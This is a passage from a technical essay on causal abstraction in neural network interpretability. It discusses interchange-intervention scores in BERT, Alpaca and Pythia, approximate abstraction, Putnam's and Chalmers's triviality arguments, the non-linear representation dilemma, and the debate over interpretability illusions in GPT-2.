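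A low score is weak evidence against an algorithm. With 16 units per layer and 8 dimensions for each variable, the algorithm with both comparisons scored 1.00, but the one with only the first comparison scored 0.90. A subspace that works as B1 in the full circuit should also work as B1 when we drop B2, so the second search probably got stuck before finding an existing match.

The high scores don't settle the level either. The full circuit and the one with only the first comparison both fit almost perfectly.

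The level is harder to determine in a second experiment, which used a BERT model trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The researchers tested an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It reached a perfect score in BERT's ninth layer. They then trained a second rotation inside the dimensions that had matched the entailment variable. This separated the dimensions almost perfectly into a record of each word, with a score of up to 0.98. So the dimensions largely stored the words "taxi" and "car" rather than the fact that a taxi is a car. When the researchers looked for the first object's identity inside the equality network's comparison in the same way, the score stayed at about 0.50.

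The same dimensions in BERT can be described as representing whether one word entails the other or as representing the two words themselves, and both descriptions do very well in swaps. The first description, which is coarser, got a perfect score, but someone who stopped testing there would have thought that BERT had already computed the relation at that point.

### Checking a price in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that is small and old by today's standards. Their version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, using soft boundaries between the variables' dimensions that sharpen during training. They gave Alpaca a lower and an upper price and asked it to say yes if an item's price fell between them. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right.

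They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task without error:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The point halfway between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
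| Bracket | The two bounds, stored together as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last column shows the score for a random rotation. Two of these baselines are higher because swaps in those algorithms change the correct answer less often. Even after allowing for that, the two boundary algorithms fit far better than the others. A score can be higher than Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model into a state from which it answers correctly.

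The rotation also worked outside the setting it was trained in. Wu and colleagues trained one for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and used it unchanged for prices between $2.51 and $5.51, where it scored 0.95. It scored 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the instruction, or with "True" and "False" as the answers. A rotation that steered the outputs only by accident would probably have failed these tests. Such accidental linear matches do occur, especially in large networks.

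Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task by checking boundaries. They point out that a score of 100% would identify a correct abstraction, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". They also acknowledge that they can only test the algorithms they think of.

### How much error to allow

Alpaca makes mistakes that the boundary algorithms never make, so a perfect match was unlikely. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines when a match is close enough. The high-level state we get by intervening and then translating may lie some distance from the one we get by translating and then intervening.

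The first definition uses the worst case. We choose a measure of distance between high-level states, compare the two results for every allowed intervention and every starting condition, and take the largest distance. If that distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. An approximate abstraction with zero tolerance is an exact τ-abstraction.

If some starting conditions are more likely than others, we can average the distance over them and still take the worst intervention. If only serious errors matter, we can instead limit the probability of an error above some size. Even then, the worst intervention may be one nobody would perform. We could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. So a further definition weights the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention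 by how likely they are, then takes the worst high-level intervention.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is less strict than any of these definitions because it averages over interventions as well as inputs. An algorithm can get one rare swap wrong every time and still score very well.

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose how to measure distance. A researcher who doesn't care whether a model predicts gender correctly can give gender a weight of zero. They also show that a small error in the low-level model can become a large one in the high-level model, depending on how much the translation magnifies differences.

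The thirteen-unit network gives a drastic example, because an output of just 0.01 marks C = 0. If we round the two weights of −0.99 to −1, the output is 0 for every input. No output changes by more than 0.01, but C is now always 1, so the network no longer performs the task even though its weights are almost the same.

### The clean algorithm and the one that copies mistakes

The choice of tolerance affects which level passes. Suppose a network gives the same outputs as the equality circuit, except that on the input 1, 0, 1, 0 it outputs 0 instead of 1. To keep things simple, we compare it with three algorithms that have no intermediate variables, and count an error as 1 and a correct output as 0:

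| Algorithm | Average error, all inputs equally likely | Average error, faulty input once in 1,000 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.063 | 0.001 | 1 |
| The correct rule plus the exception | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always output 0 | 0.438 | 0.466 | 1 |

If we require a perfect match, only the rule with the exception passes. If we allow an average error of 0.1, the correct rule passes too. The worst-case error can't distinguish the correct rule from an algorithm that ignores its input, because each is completely wrong at least once.

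A real network makes many mistakes, and each one we add to the algorithm improves the fit. Wu and colleagues note that an algorithm that explained Alpaca's errors could score 100%, even though Alpaca is right only 85% of the time. If we kept adding mistakes, we would end up with the network's own arithmetic, which reproduces every mistake but isn't a simple description. Tolerating more mismatch allows simpler algorithms that describe the network less accurately.

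An agent looking for copies of itself has to choose between the two descriptions of its algorithm. Suppose its network checks prices the way Alpaca does, and another machine uses the same boundary checks but never makes a mistake. The machine runs the agent's algorithm if that algorithm is the clean price check, but not if the algorithm includes the mistakes. We can use the theory to measure how far each description is from the network, but not to decide how much distance is acceptable. A tolerance that suits an engineer might therefore lead an agent to miscount its copies.

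### How sure a score can be

Most published scores are averages over a sample of swaps, and many come from the best of several attempts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives rules for calculating their margin of error. The first step is to state which inputs and interventions the score is meant to cover. The score is then defined as the average over all of them, and the sample average is an estimate of it.

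For a sample size fixed in advance, a standard bound says that the true average lies within ε of the estimate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of swaps is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. The 95% guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it. Asiaee also uses confidence sequences, which are wider at first but remain valid however often researchers check the score. A version that adapts to the variance of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in his experiments. If researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, they can reweight the results so that the estimate still applies to the original population. If they test many candidates and report the best, they have to widen the margins.

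In one experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy and compressed its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. He treated each compressed network as a candidate abstraction of the original. In each test he swapped the values of some of the remaining units between two images, choosing each unit with probability p. For the compression that kept the 256 most variable units, the estimated agreement was 0.99 when p was 0.1 and 0.69 when p was 0.5. At p = 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify that the agreement was above 0.90.

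So the same pair of models can score as a near-perfect match or a poor one, depending on how drastic the swaps are. More data would make either score more precise, but would not determine which one we should use.

Asiaee also tested GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. He started with a corrupted prompt, restored the internal values of a few attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between words), and measured how much of the normal behaviour came back. Restoring three heads recovered 96% of it, and restoring thirteen recovered 97%. Both sets passed a certified threshold of 95%, so the certification gives no basis for choosing between the two explanations. Asiaee writes that the method makes an estimate reliable but does not establish that the abstraction captures the causal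 structure of interest.

### Two inputs that always agree

Even with a perfect score and no sampling error, a variable in the algorithm can be matched to the wrong variable in the system. Take a system with two inputs, X1 and X2. It copies X1 into X3 and X3 into the output, X5. It also copies X2 into X4, which affects nothing. Suppose the only inputs that ever occur are (0,0) and (1,1). The candidate algorithm is a chain in which Y1 sets Y2 and Y2 sets Y3. We correctly match Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but we match Y1 with X2, which has no effect on the output.

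| | System: X2, X3, X5 | Algorithm: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Inputs (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Inputs (0,0), X3 held at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Inputs (1,1), X3 held at 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Inputs (1,0), which never occur | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The match is perfect in the first four rows, which cover the permitted inputs with and without a change to the middle variable. But the algorithm falsely implies that X2 causes the output, and this error only shows up in the last row.

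A natural defence of the theory is that any causal claim needs assumptions about the inputs. If an algorithm fits a system on a finite set of inputs, we can always build another system that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on some new one. For example, we could number the inputs and have the system ignore the number unless it is higher than any we have tested. No definition can protect against that. On this view, the algorithm in the puzzle is acceptable if we state the condition that X1 equals X2, just as we accept explanations of a network's behaviour on ordinary images even though we know that specially constructed images would fool it.

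The condition makes all the predictions correct, but the algorithm still misdescribes what happens inside the system on (0,0) and (1,1). If we look inside a network to learn how it works, and to use that knowledge to predict what it will do in new cases, then a description that gives the wrong cause has failed even before we test it on a new case.

I doubt the puzzle is a flaw in causal abstraction itself, because it depends on a restriction we can drop.

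The swaps in the table change only the middle variable. If we also copy the value of X2 from the (1,1) run into the (0,0) run, the system still outputs 0 while the algorithm outputs 1, so the match fails. But this swap creates a combination, X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, that the system never reaches on its own. If we count only the states a system can reach on its own, as we did to make the thirteen-unit network pass, we must exclude this swap, and we miss the error it exposes.

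An agent with two cameras that always show the same scene could match its algorithm to its own hardware perfectly and still be wrong about which camera it sees through.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, is a rival test that also copies values between runs. It uses the algorithm to choose swaps that should make no difference, but never runs the algorithm with a changed value. If, according to the algorithm, only the sum of two digits matters at some point, we can replace the network's state at that point with the state from any other input that has the same sum. Parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out can take their values from any input. The test then checks whether the network performs as well as before on average.

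Causal scrubbing also treats the paths through the network separately. If one unit feeds two later units, scrubbing can give each of them the unit's value from a different run, which an ordinary interchange intervention doesn't allow. This can expose errors that ordinary interchange interventions miss. In the puzzle, if we treat the two inputs as separate parts, the algorithm implies that X1 doesn't matter. Scrubbing would therefore replace X1 with its value from a random run, and the output would change.

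However, scrubbing always accepts the hypothesis that every detail of the network's state matters, because that hypothesis permits no swaps. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors on different inputs can cancel out, whereas interchange-intervention accuracy counts each error. Each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects, so whether we conclude that the network runs a given algorithm can depend on which test we use.

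## Without limits on the mapping, every algorithm for a task fits

Each test so far has limited the mappings a researcher may try, for example to groups of units or to rotations. Without such a limit, far more algorithms pass. Philosophers discussed the same problem decades ago, using rocks as their example rather than neural networks.

### A rock that runs any automaton

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through Putnam's argument using his own example. The automaton has no inputs and alternates between states A and B, so over seven minutes it passes through ABABABA. The physical system can be any ordinary object, such as a rock.

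Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can collect all the physical states it passes through in the first minute and call that collection s1, do the same for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since the rock never repeats a state, no state appears in two collections. We then define a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6". If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through ABABABA. To match a different automaton, we only have to group the collections differently. If running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the rock would have a mind, so Putnam concludes that computation can't be the basis of a theory of mind.

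Chalmers objects that the rock fails to support the right counterfactuals. A system that runs the automaton must go from a to b however it got into a, but Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to this rock in these seven minutes. If something had knocked the rock in the third minute, it might have ended up in a state on neither list. An automaton can also have rules that a particular run never uses, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to these rules. The rock therefore matches only a trace of the automaton, which is the sequence of states from a single run. Chalmers doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that a and b are arbitrary lists of states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

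Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals matter here. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite time. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a part of someone's brain that happened to be inactive would make some counterfactuals about the brain false, but it is hard to believe that the person's experience would change. Causal abstraction relies on counterfactuals, as Chalmers's account does, because it compares what two models do under interventions.

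### A clock, a dial and a video camera

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We map the successive clock states with the dial at 1 to the successive states of the automaton. If some of the automaton's states never come up, we map them to the clock states with the dial at 2, and so on. As long as the clock never runs out of new states, all of the automaton's rules hold reliably, including the ones this run doesn't use. So any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states just follow one another in a line until they start to repeat.

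Automata that take inputs are harder to match, and a rock that doesn't respond to anything can't run them. Putnam claimed that a system runs every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If so, functionalism, which says that minds depend on internal organisation, would reduce to behaviourism.

Putnam's construction again fails to cover inputs that didn't occur, and Chalmers repairs it by adding an input memory, which enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. After any sequence, we map the system's state to the state the automaton would have reached. A dial covers the automaton's remaining states. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we attach an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it runs the second machine's automaton, although it never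 checks whether a number is prime. Chalmers remarks that people with the right behaviour would run a given automaton as long as they carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket.

When a system runs two automata and one implements the other, we might try to avoid this by attributing the system's mind to the simpler one. But this rule would give the same mind to any two systems that behave alike, provided their minds come from running automata with the same input-output behaviour. Any two such automata both implement some smaller automaton with that behaviour, and the rule would attribute both minds to it.

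### Giving each component its own place

Chalmers thinks the problem is that a state of such an automaton has no parts. He proposes combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of components. A rule determines each component's next value from the earlier values and the inputs. A system implements one of these automata only if it has a distinct physical region for each component and the rules hold for every combination of component values.

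This blocks the trick with the memory. Suppose a box stores the sixteen answers to the equality task, and we put a memory beside it that records the inputs. We can work out B1 and B2 from that record, and we could even assign B1 to the part that records the first pair and B2 to the part that records the second. But changing the record of the first pair doesn't change the box's answer, whereas changing B1 in the equality circuit changes the output.

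A combinatorial automaton with finitely many states can't compute anything that an ordinary one can't, so the extra protection comes entirely from the stricter conditions for implementing it. Constructive abstraction imposes similar conditions, because each variable of the algorithm needs its own cluster of units. But once we allow translations, a variable can depend on every unit in a layer, so it no longer needs its own cluster.

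### Five premises and a theorem

Sutter and colleagues worked out what happens when the translation can be any reversible function. Their alignment map, the function that translates hidden states into candidate variables, treats each hidden layer separately. It leaves the inputs unchanged and takes the network's most probable output as its answer. The only interventions allowed are those that copy in values from other runs, which may themselves contain swaps. They prove that an algorithm fits the network perfectly under some map if five premises hold:

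1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different hidden states.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some state of that layer makes it the network's single most probable output.
4. The order of computation matches. The network has room to give each variable its own unit, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
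5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm for every input.

### How the proof builds the map

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the equality circuit and its rival, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 but gives the same outputs. Suppose a network performs the task on zeros and ones and meets the premises.

We number the inputs by reading them as binary, so 1, 1, 0, 0 is 12 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is 8. We then describe the states of one hidden layer with three coordinates: one for the first comparison, one for the second, and a spare. The state for input 12 becomes (12, 12, 12), and the state for input 8 becomes (8, 8, 8). This works because no two inputs share a hidden state.

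Every coordinate now identifies the whole input. We read off B1 by looking up the input that its coordinate identifies and running the circuit on that input. For example, coordinate 12 identifies an input whose first two digits match, so B1 is 1. We can read off the rival's comparisons in the same way.

If we copy the first coordinate from the run on input 8 into the run on input 12, we get (8, 12, 12). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. In the equality circuit, the first comparison is 0 for input 8 and the second is 1 for input 12, so the output should be 0. We let (8, 12, 12) stand for an unused hidden state from which the network outputs 0. In the rival, both comparisons are 0 and the output should be 1, so we instead choose an unused state from which the network outputs 1.

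| | Coordinates | Equality circuit's output | Rival's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 0 | (12, 12, 12) | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | (8, 8, 8) | 0 | 0 |
| First coordinate swapped | (8, 12, 12) | 0 | 1 |

The general proof does this one layer at a time. Only countably many hidden states arise, even with swaps, while a single coordinate can take any real value, so each state can have its own number. The network's output changes continuously, so if one state clearly leads to a given answer, all the states very close to it do too. This provides enough hidden states to assign to the swapped combinations. The spare coordinate, which no swap touches, stores the earlier variables for use in later layers.

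In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. We find a variable's value by running the algorithm ourselves, and a swap succeeds because we chose a hidden state that leads to the right answer. The network only needs a different hidden state for each input and some hidden states that lead to each answer. The hidden layer has the same role as Chalmers's input memory. Requiring separate components no longer rules out such a map, because every coordinate contains the whole record of the input.

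### Which networks meet the premises

Networks that process text or digital images have countably many possible inputs, but a network that takes lists of arbitrary real numbers has, at least in theory, uncountably many.

The second premise is more doubtful, since a ReLU unit turns every negative number into zero, so it can erase differences between inputs. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Sutter and colleagues prove that random weights preserve all the information about the input with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. Training could change this, so they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network and repeated this with ten random seeds. They never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The proof also requires later layers to keep the states created by swaps distinct. Geiger and colleagues paraphrase the premise as requiring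 the steps between layers to be roughly reversible.

The thirteen-unit network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand doesn't satisfy the theorem's second premise. The first two units of its first hidden layer are both 0 whether the first pair of inputs is 0, 0 or 1, 1, so the sixteen inputs produce only nine different hidden states. The theorem's conclusion is also false for this network. Suppose an algorithm first copies A1 and later compares the copy with A2. It outputs 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0, but 0 if we replace the copy with the one from the input 1, 1, 0, 0. In the network, these two inputs produce identical hidden layers, so swapping hidden values between them can't change the output, whatever map we use.

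The third premise can fail if a language model's last hidden layer has so few dimensions that some words in its vocabulary can never be the most probable. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found this is rare in practice. The fourth premise excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers, so a chain of twenty steps doesn't fit a three-layer network. For large models, this rules out few of the algorithms anyone would propose.

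A real chip also stores each value with limited precision. A 16-bit unit has only 65,536 possible values, so it can't hold a different number for each of a million inputs. Several units together could, and a finite version of the construction may still work if the network has enough spare states. But the proof no longer guarantees that it will, so we have to count the states.

### Only behaviour is left

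Sutter and colleagues summarise their result as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. The theorem is narrower, because its fifth premise requires the algorithm and the network to have the same outputs. It therefore doesn't imply that a network that adds two numbers can be mapped to an algorithm that multiplies them.

We can also infer from the theorem that an unrestricted criterion distinguishes suitable networks only by their behaviour. If two networks meet the premises about inputs, layers and outputs and always give the same answers, every algorithm for the task that fits into both counts as running on both. We could use interventions to distinguish the equality circuit from its rival when we compared the circuits directly, but with unrestricted maps we can't use them to determine which of the two a network runs. This is close to Putnam's conclusion that functionalism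 would imply behaviourism.

Oddly, the networks that escape do so because they discard information about their inputs. The thirteen-unit network doesn't run the algorithm that copies A1, because it keeps only the comparisons between its inputs. If we give its first hidden layer four extra units that copy the inputs and feed into nothing, every input has its own hidden state, and the construction works for the copying algorithm. The extra units do the same job as the video camera in the pocket. An agent that used this criterion to look for copies of itself would find more of them among machines that store information they never use.

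### What a trained map can do

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to find by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment with random vectors as objects, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units that got more than 99% of the answers right. They tried three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the units as they are, and a search picks the units for each variable.
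- The linear map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.
- The non-linear map is a reversible neural network. Each of its steps adds to one part of the state something it computes from another part, so we can undo the step by subtracting.

They scored each map by its interchange-intervention accuracy on inputs not used to train it. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that uses both comparisons and the one that uses only the first both fit much worse in the third layer. With the more powerful non-linear map, both fit almost perfectly in all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the comparisons are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later, when that pattern depends on the choice of map.

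The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near chance (50%) with all three kinds of map. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues investigated it. When they trained the non-linear map on the full set of 1.28 million examples, its training accuracy didn't get above 55%. When they used only 1,000 examples, its training accuracy was more than 99%.

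The hidden states still contain the first object's identity, since no two inputs produced the same state, but it is hard to extract. In the third layer, the two closest states with the same comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the two closest with different results were about 0.015 apart. The corresponding distances between inputs were 0.085 and 0.16. So the network pushes inputs with the same comparison results very close together. A map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object, and Sutter and colleagues think theirs lacked the capacity. I take its failure as evidence about the map they trained, because a larger one might have succeeded.

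With the most complex map, the algorithm with both comparisons scored over 80% even on equality networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These are very small by current standards. In the task, called indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

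Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with all four. The alignment was near-perfect even for models with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues report 100% for some of these. The two smallest models had lower alignment scores after full training than before it, possibly because late training made their hidden states too similar for the map to separate easily.

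The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task. They also don't meet the exact definition of an abstraction, which requires the network to match the algorithm even without interventions. The map is reversible, so translating a state there and back without a swap changes nothing, and the random network gives its usual wrong answers. The agreement appears only after swaps. A swap leaves the state with coordinates from two different runs, like (8, 12, 12), and training can adjust the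 map so that it turns such mixtures into states that lead to the right answer. Researchers therefore need to check a high score on swaps against the network's accuracy on ordinary runs.

That check wouldn't help with a network that solves the task. The trained equality network passes it easily, and the theorem applies to any network that passes it and meets the other premises.

### More accuracy or a simpler map

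Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses but stores in some other way, while allowing any reversible map makes almost every algorithm for the task fit. In between, a more complex map usually gives a higher score, and we have no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

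Some evidence suggests that networks store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that mark a symbol's position by the size of its vector. But they write that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's causal variables non-linearly. A researcher could therefore reasonably start with linear maps. This choice still rests on an unproven assumption about how such models work, and even linear maps can produce false matches.

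Researchers had a similar debate about probing classifiers, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has computed. Some researchers proposed measuring how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, and others proposed penalising complex probes or reporting accuracy and complexity together. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved. A powerful alignment map raises the same problem for interventions, which had seemed to avoid it.

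They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment, since the linear score followed the model's performance while the non-linear score was near-perfect from the start. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task as well. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think that the features are linear.

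### Maps that fail on new names

One reply to the theorem is that it describes an extreme form of overfitting. Building the map requires perfect information about the network's hidden states and how its later layers respond to every swap. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited sample, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

The experiments support this only in part. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the recipient task on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with entirely different names. A map that captured a general variable for the order of the names should have scored well on those sentences too. But the maps in the main experiments did work on test examples that weren't in the training data.

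Geiger and colleagues emphasise that the maps were hard to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but not of the comparison algorithms, or of the recipient task, where reversible networks reached near-perfect scores even on models with random weights. Difficulty of training may exclude some unwanted algorithms but not all, and which ones it excludes depends on the size of the map and the amount of data. How well a map generalises could still serve as a rule for choosing among algorithms.

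### Accepting the permissive notion

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments that seems to affect any purely causal account of implementation. They are still inclined to keep their permissive definition, because a mapped algorithm gives the right answer to every what-if question. Requiring the mapping to be natural, or requiring independent grounds for saying that the network's internal states represent the right things, would need some other justification.

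They even see a constructive side to the theorem. Results in control theory imply that any system that regulates its environment well must contain a model of it. Researchers usually treat these results as discoveries about what successful agents have in common, although these results restrict the mapping no more than Sutter and colleagues do. We could likewise read the proof as a recipe for controlling a network. Given any suitable algorithm for the task, it specifies which operations on the hidden states would make the network respond as the algorithm does.

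As with the circuit that has no B2, they look to explanation for the missing constraint. An explanation should also help us predict what a system will do after further training or on a task nobody has fully defined. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this with the equality circuit. We then expect the child to do the same with arrows that point up or down. This works only if two matching arrows set the same internal variable in the child's mind as two matching faces do. If that variable exists only through an elaborate mapping built for shapes and faces, we have no reason to expect arrows to set it too.

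I find this convincing as an account of why some true claims about implementation explain so little. But the claims are still true, so an agent looking for itself has to count them all. With unrestricted maps, its copies would include every network that behaves as it does, has room for its algorithm and keeps enough information about its inputs, even one that compares different pairs of objects. If the agent narrows the class of maps to exclude some of these networks, it needs a reason to choose one class over another. Geiger and colleagues suspect that the right restrictions will differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another. An agent searching for its algorithm in both might then need a different standard for each.

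## False matches under linear mappings

The proof that almost any algorithm fits relies on maps that look up each input and run the algorithm on it. A rotation can't do this, because it only takes weighted sums of a layer's units. We might therefore try to exclude the unwanted algorithms by allowing only rotations, or only linear maps. This would work if networks stored their variables linearly and linear maps never matched a variable that the network doesn't use.

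### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a high-level concept, such as gender or tense, as a direction in the space of its hidden states. If so, we can measure the concept with a weighted sum of units and strengthen it by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the strengthening effect in its definition for yes-or-no attributes, requiring that moving a state along the attribute's direction make the attribute more probable.

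The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects evidence for the hypothesis that neural networks represent concepts linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent places and dates linearly, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model where hidden concepts generate text, learning to predict the next word leads to linear representations whatever the network's architecture.

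The clearest exceptions are small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and learn to repeat it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), the smallest of these, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored the symbols at different magnitudes, much as the number 3.7 stores two digits on the same line at different scales. No direction isolates the symbol stored at one magnitude, so a rotation can't separate the symbols. Networks with 128 or more units learned a separate linear subspace for each position.

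*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Researchers have used both rotations and invertible linear maps as alignment maps. Rotations preserve all lengths and angles, whereas invertible linear maps can change them by stretching or slanting the space.

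All this evidence is about whether linear maps can find the variables a network has, but a linear map might still find a variable the network doesn't use.

### A direction made of two useless parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Of its three hidden units, h1 and h3 equal x, and h2 is always 0. The output is 2 × h2 + h3.

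The input reaches the output only through h3. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected, because it varies with the input but affects nothing. They call h2 dormant, because it stays constant but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5. Swapping h1 alone or h2 alone does nothing. But we can also treat the sum of h1 and h2 as one variable and their difference as another, which is a rotation by 45 degrees apart from scale. The sum is 1 on the first run and 5 on the second. To raise it to 5 without changing the difference, we have to add 2 to both units:

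| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h1 swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of h1 and h2 swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The sum passes the test as well as h3 does. It gets its information about the input from h1 and its influence on the output from h2, although nothing in the network connects h1 and h2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

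They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the person who receives something. Each layer of the model contains a block that expands its state to 3,072 units and then compresses the result to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded state have no effect. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one such block that encodes which of two people the sentence mentions first. Earlier work had found that this block contributes very little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the main channel to which every block adds its output.

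They measured how much a swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's scores. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average, which was the purpose of the swap.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
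| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the main channel | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole main channel | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the block depends on a part that can't influence anything by itself, and swapping the entire block doesn't produce the effect. The direction in the main channel keeps most of its effect when the researchers remove the corresponding part. After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, they could even find a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

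### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main pattern in GPT-2, with scores of about 70% in the main channel and 4% in the block, but they interpret it differently and reject the label "interpretability illusion". Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original article (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

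Their main objection is that a direction the network uses can still have a disconnected part. The inputs make a layer's state vary in certain directions, and changes in certain directions have no effect on the output of the later weights. There is no reason for the two sets of directions to be at right angles, so a real variable will usually lie partly in a direction that has no effect on that output.

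Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h3. If we remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8. The check for illusions would therefore reject the one unit that carries the signal. They add that rescaling the remainder to unit length would make this worse, but the output then becomes 5, the correct answer. Rescaling also gives 5 for the sum of h1 and h2, so the check still can't distinguish h3 from that sum. Because this network has only one output, the remainder lies along the same line whatever direction we start with. We can therefore learn little from this example about a block with 768 outputs.

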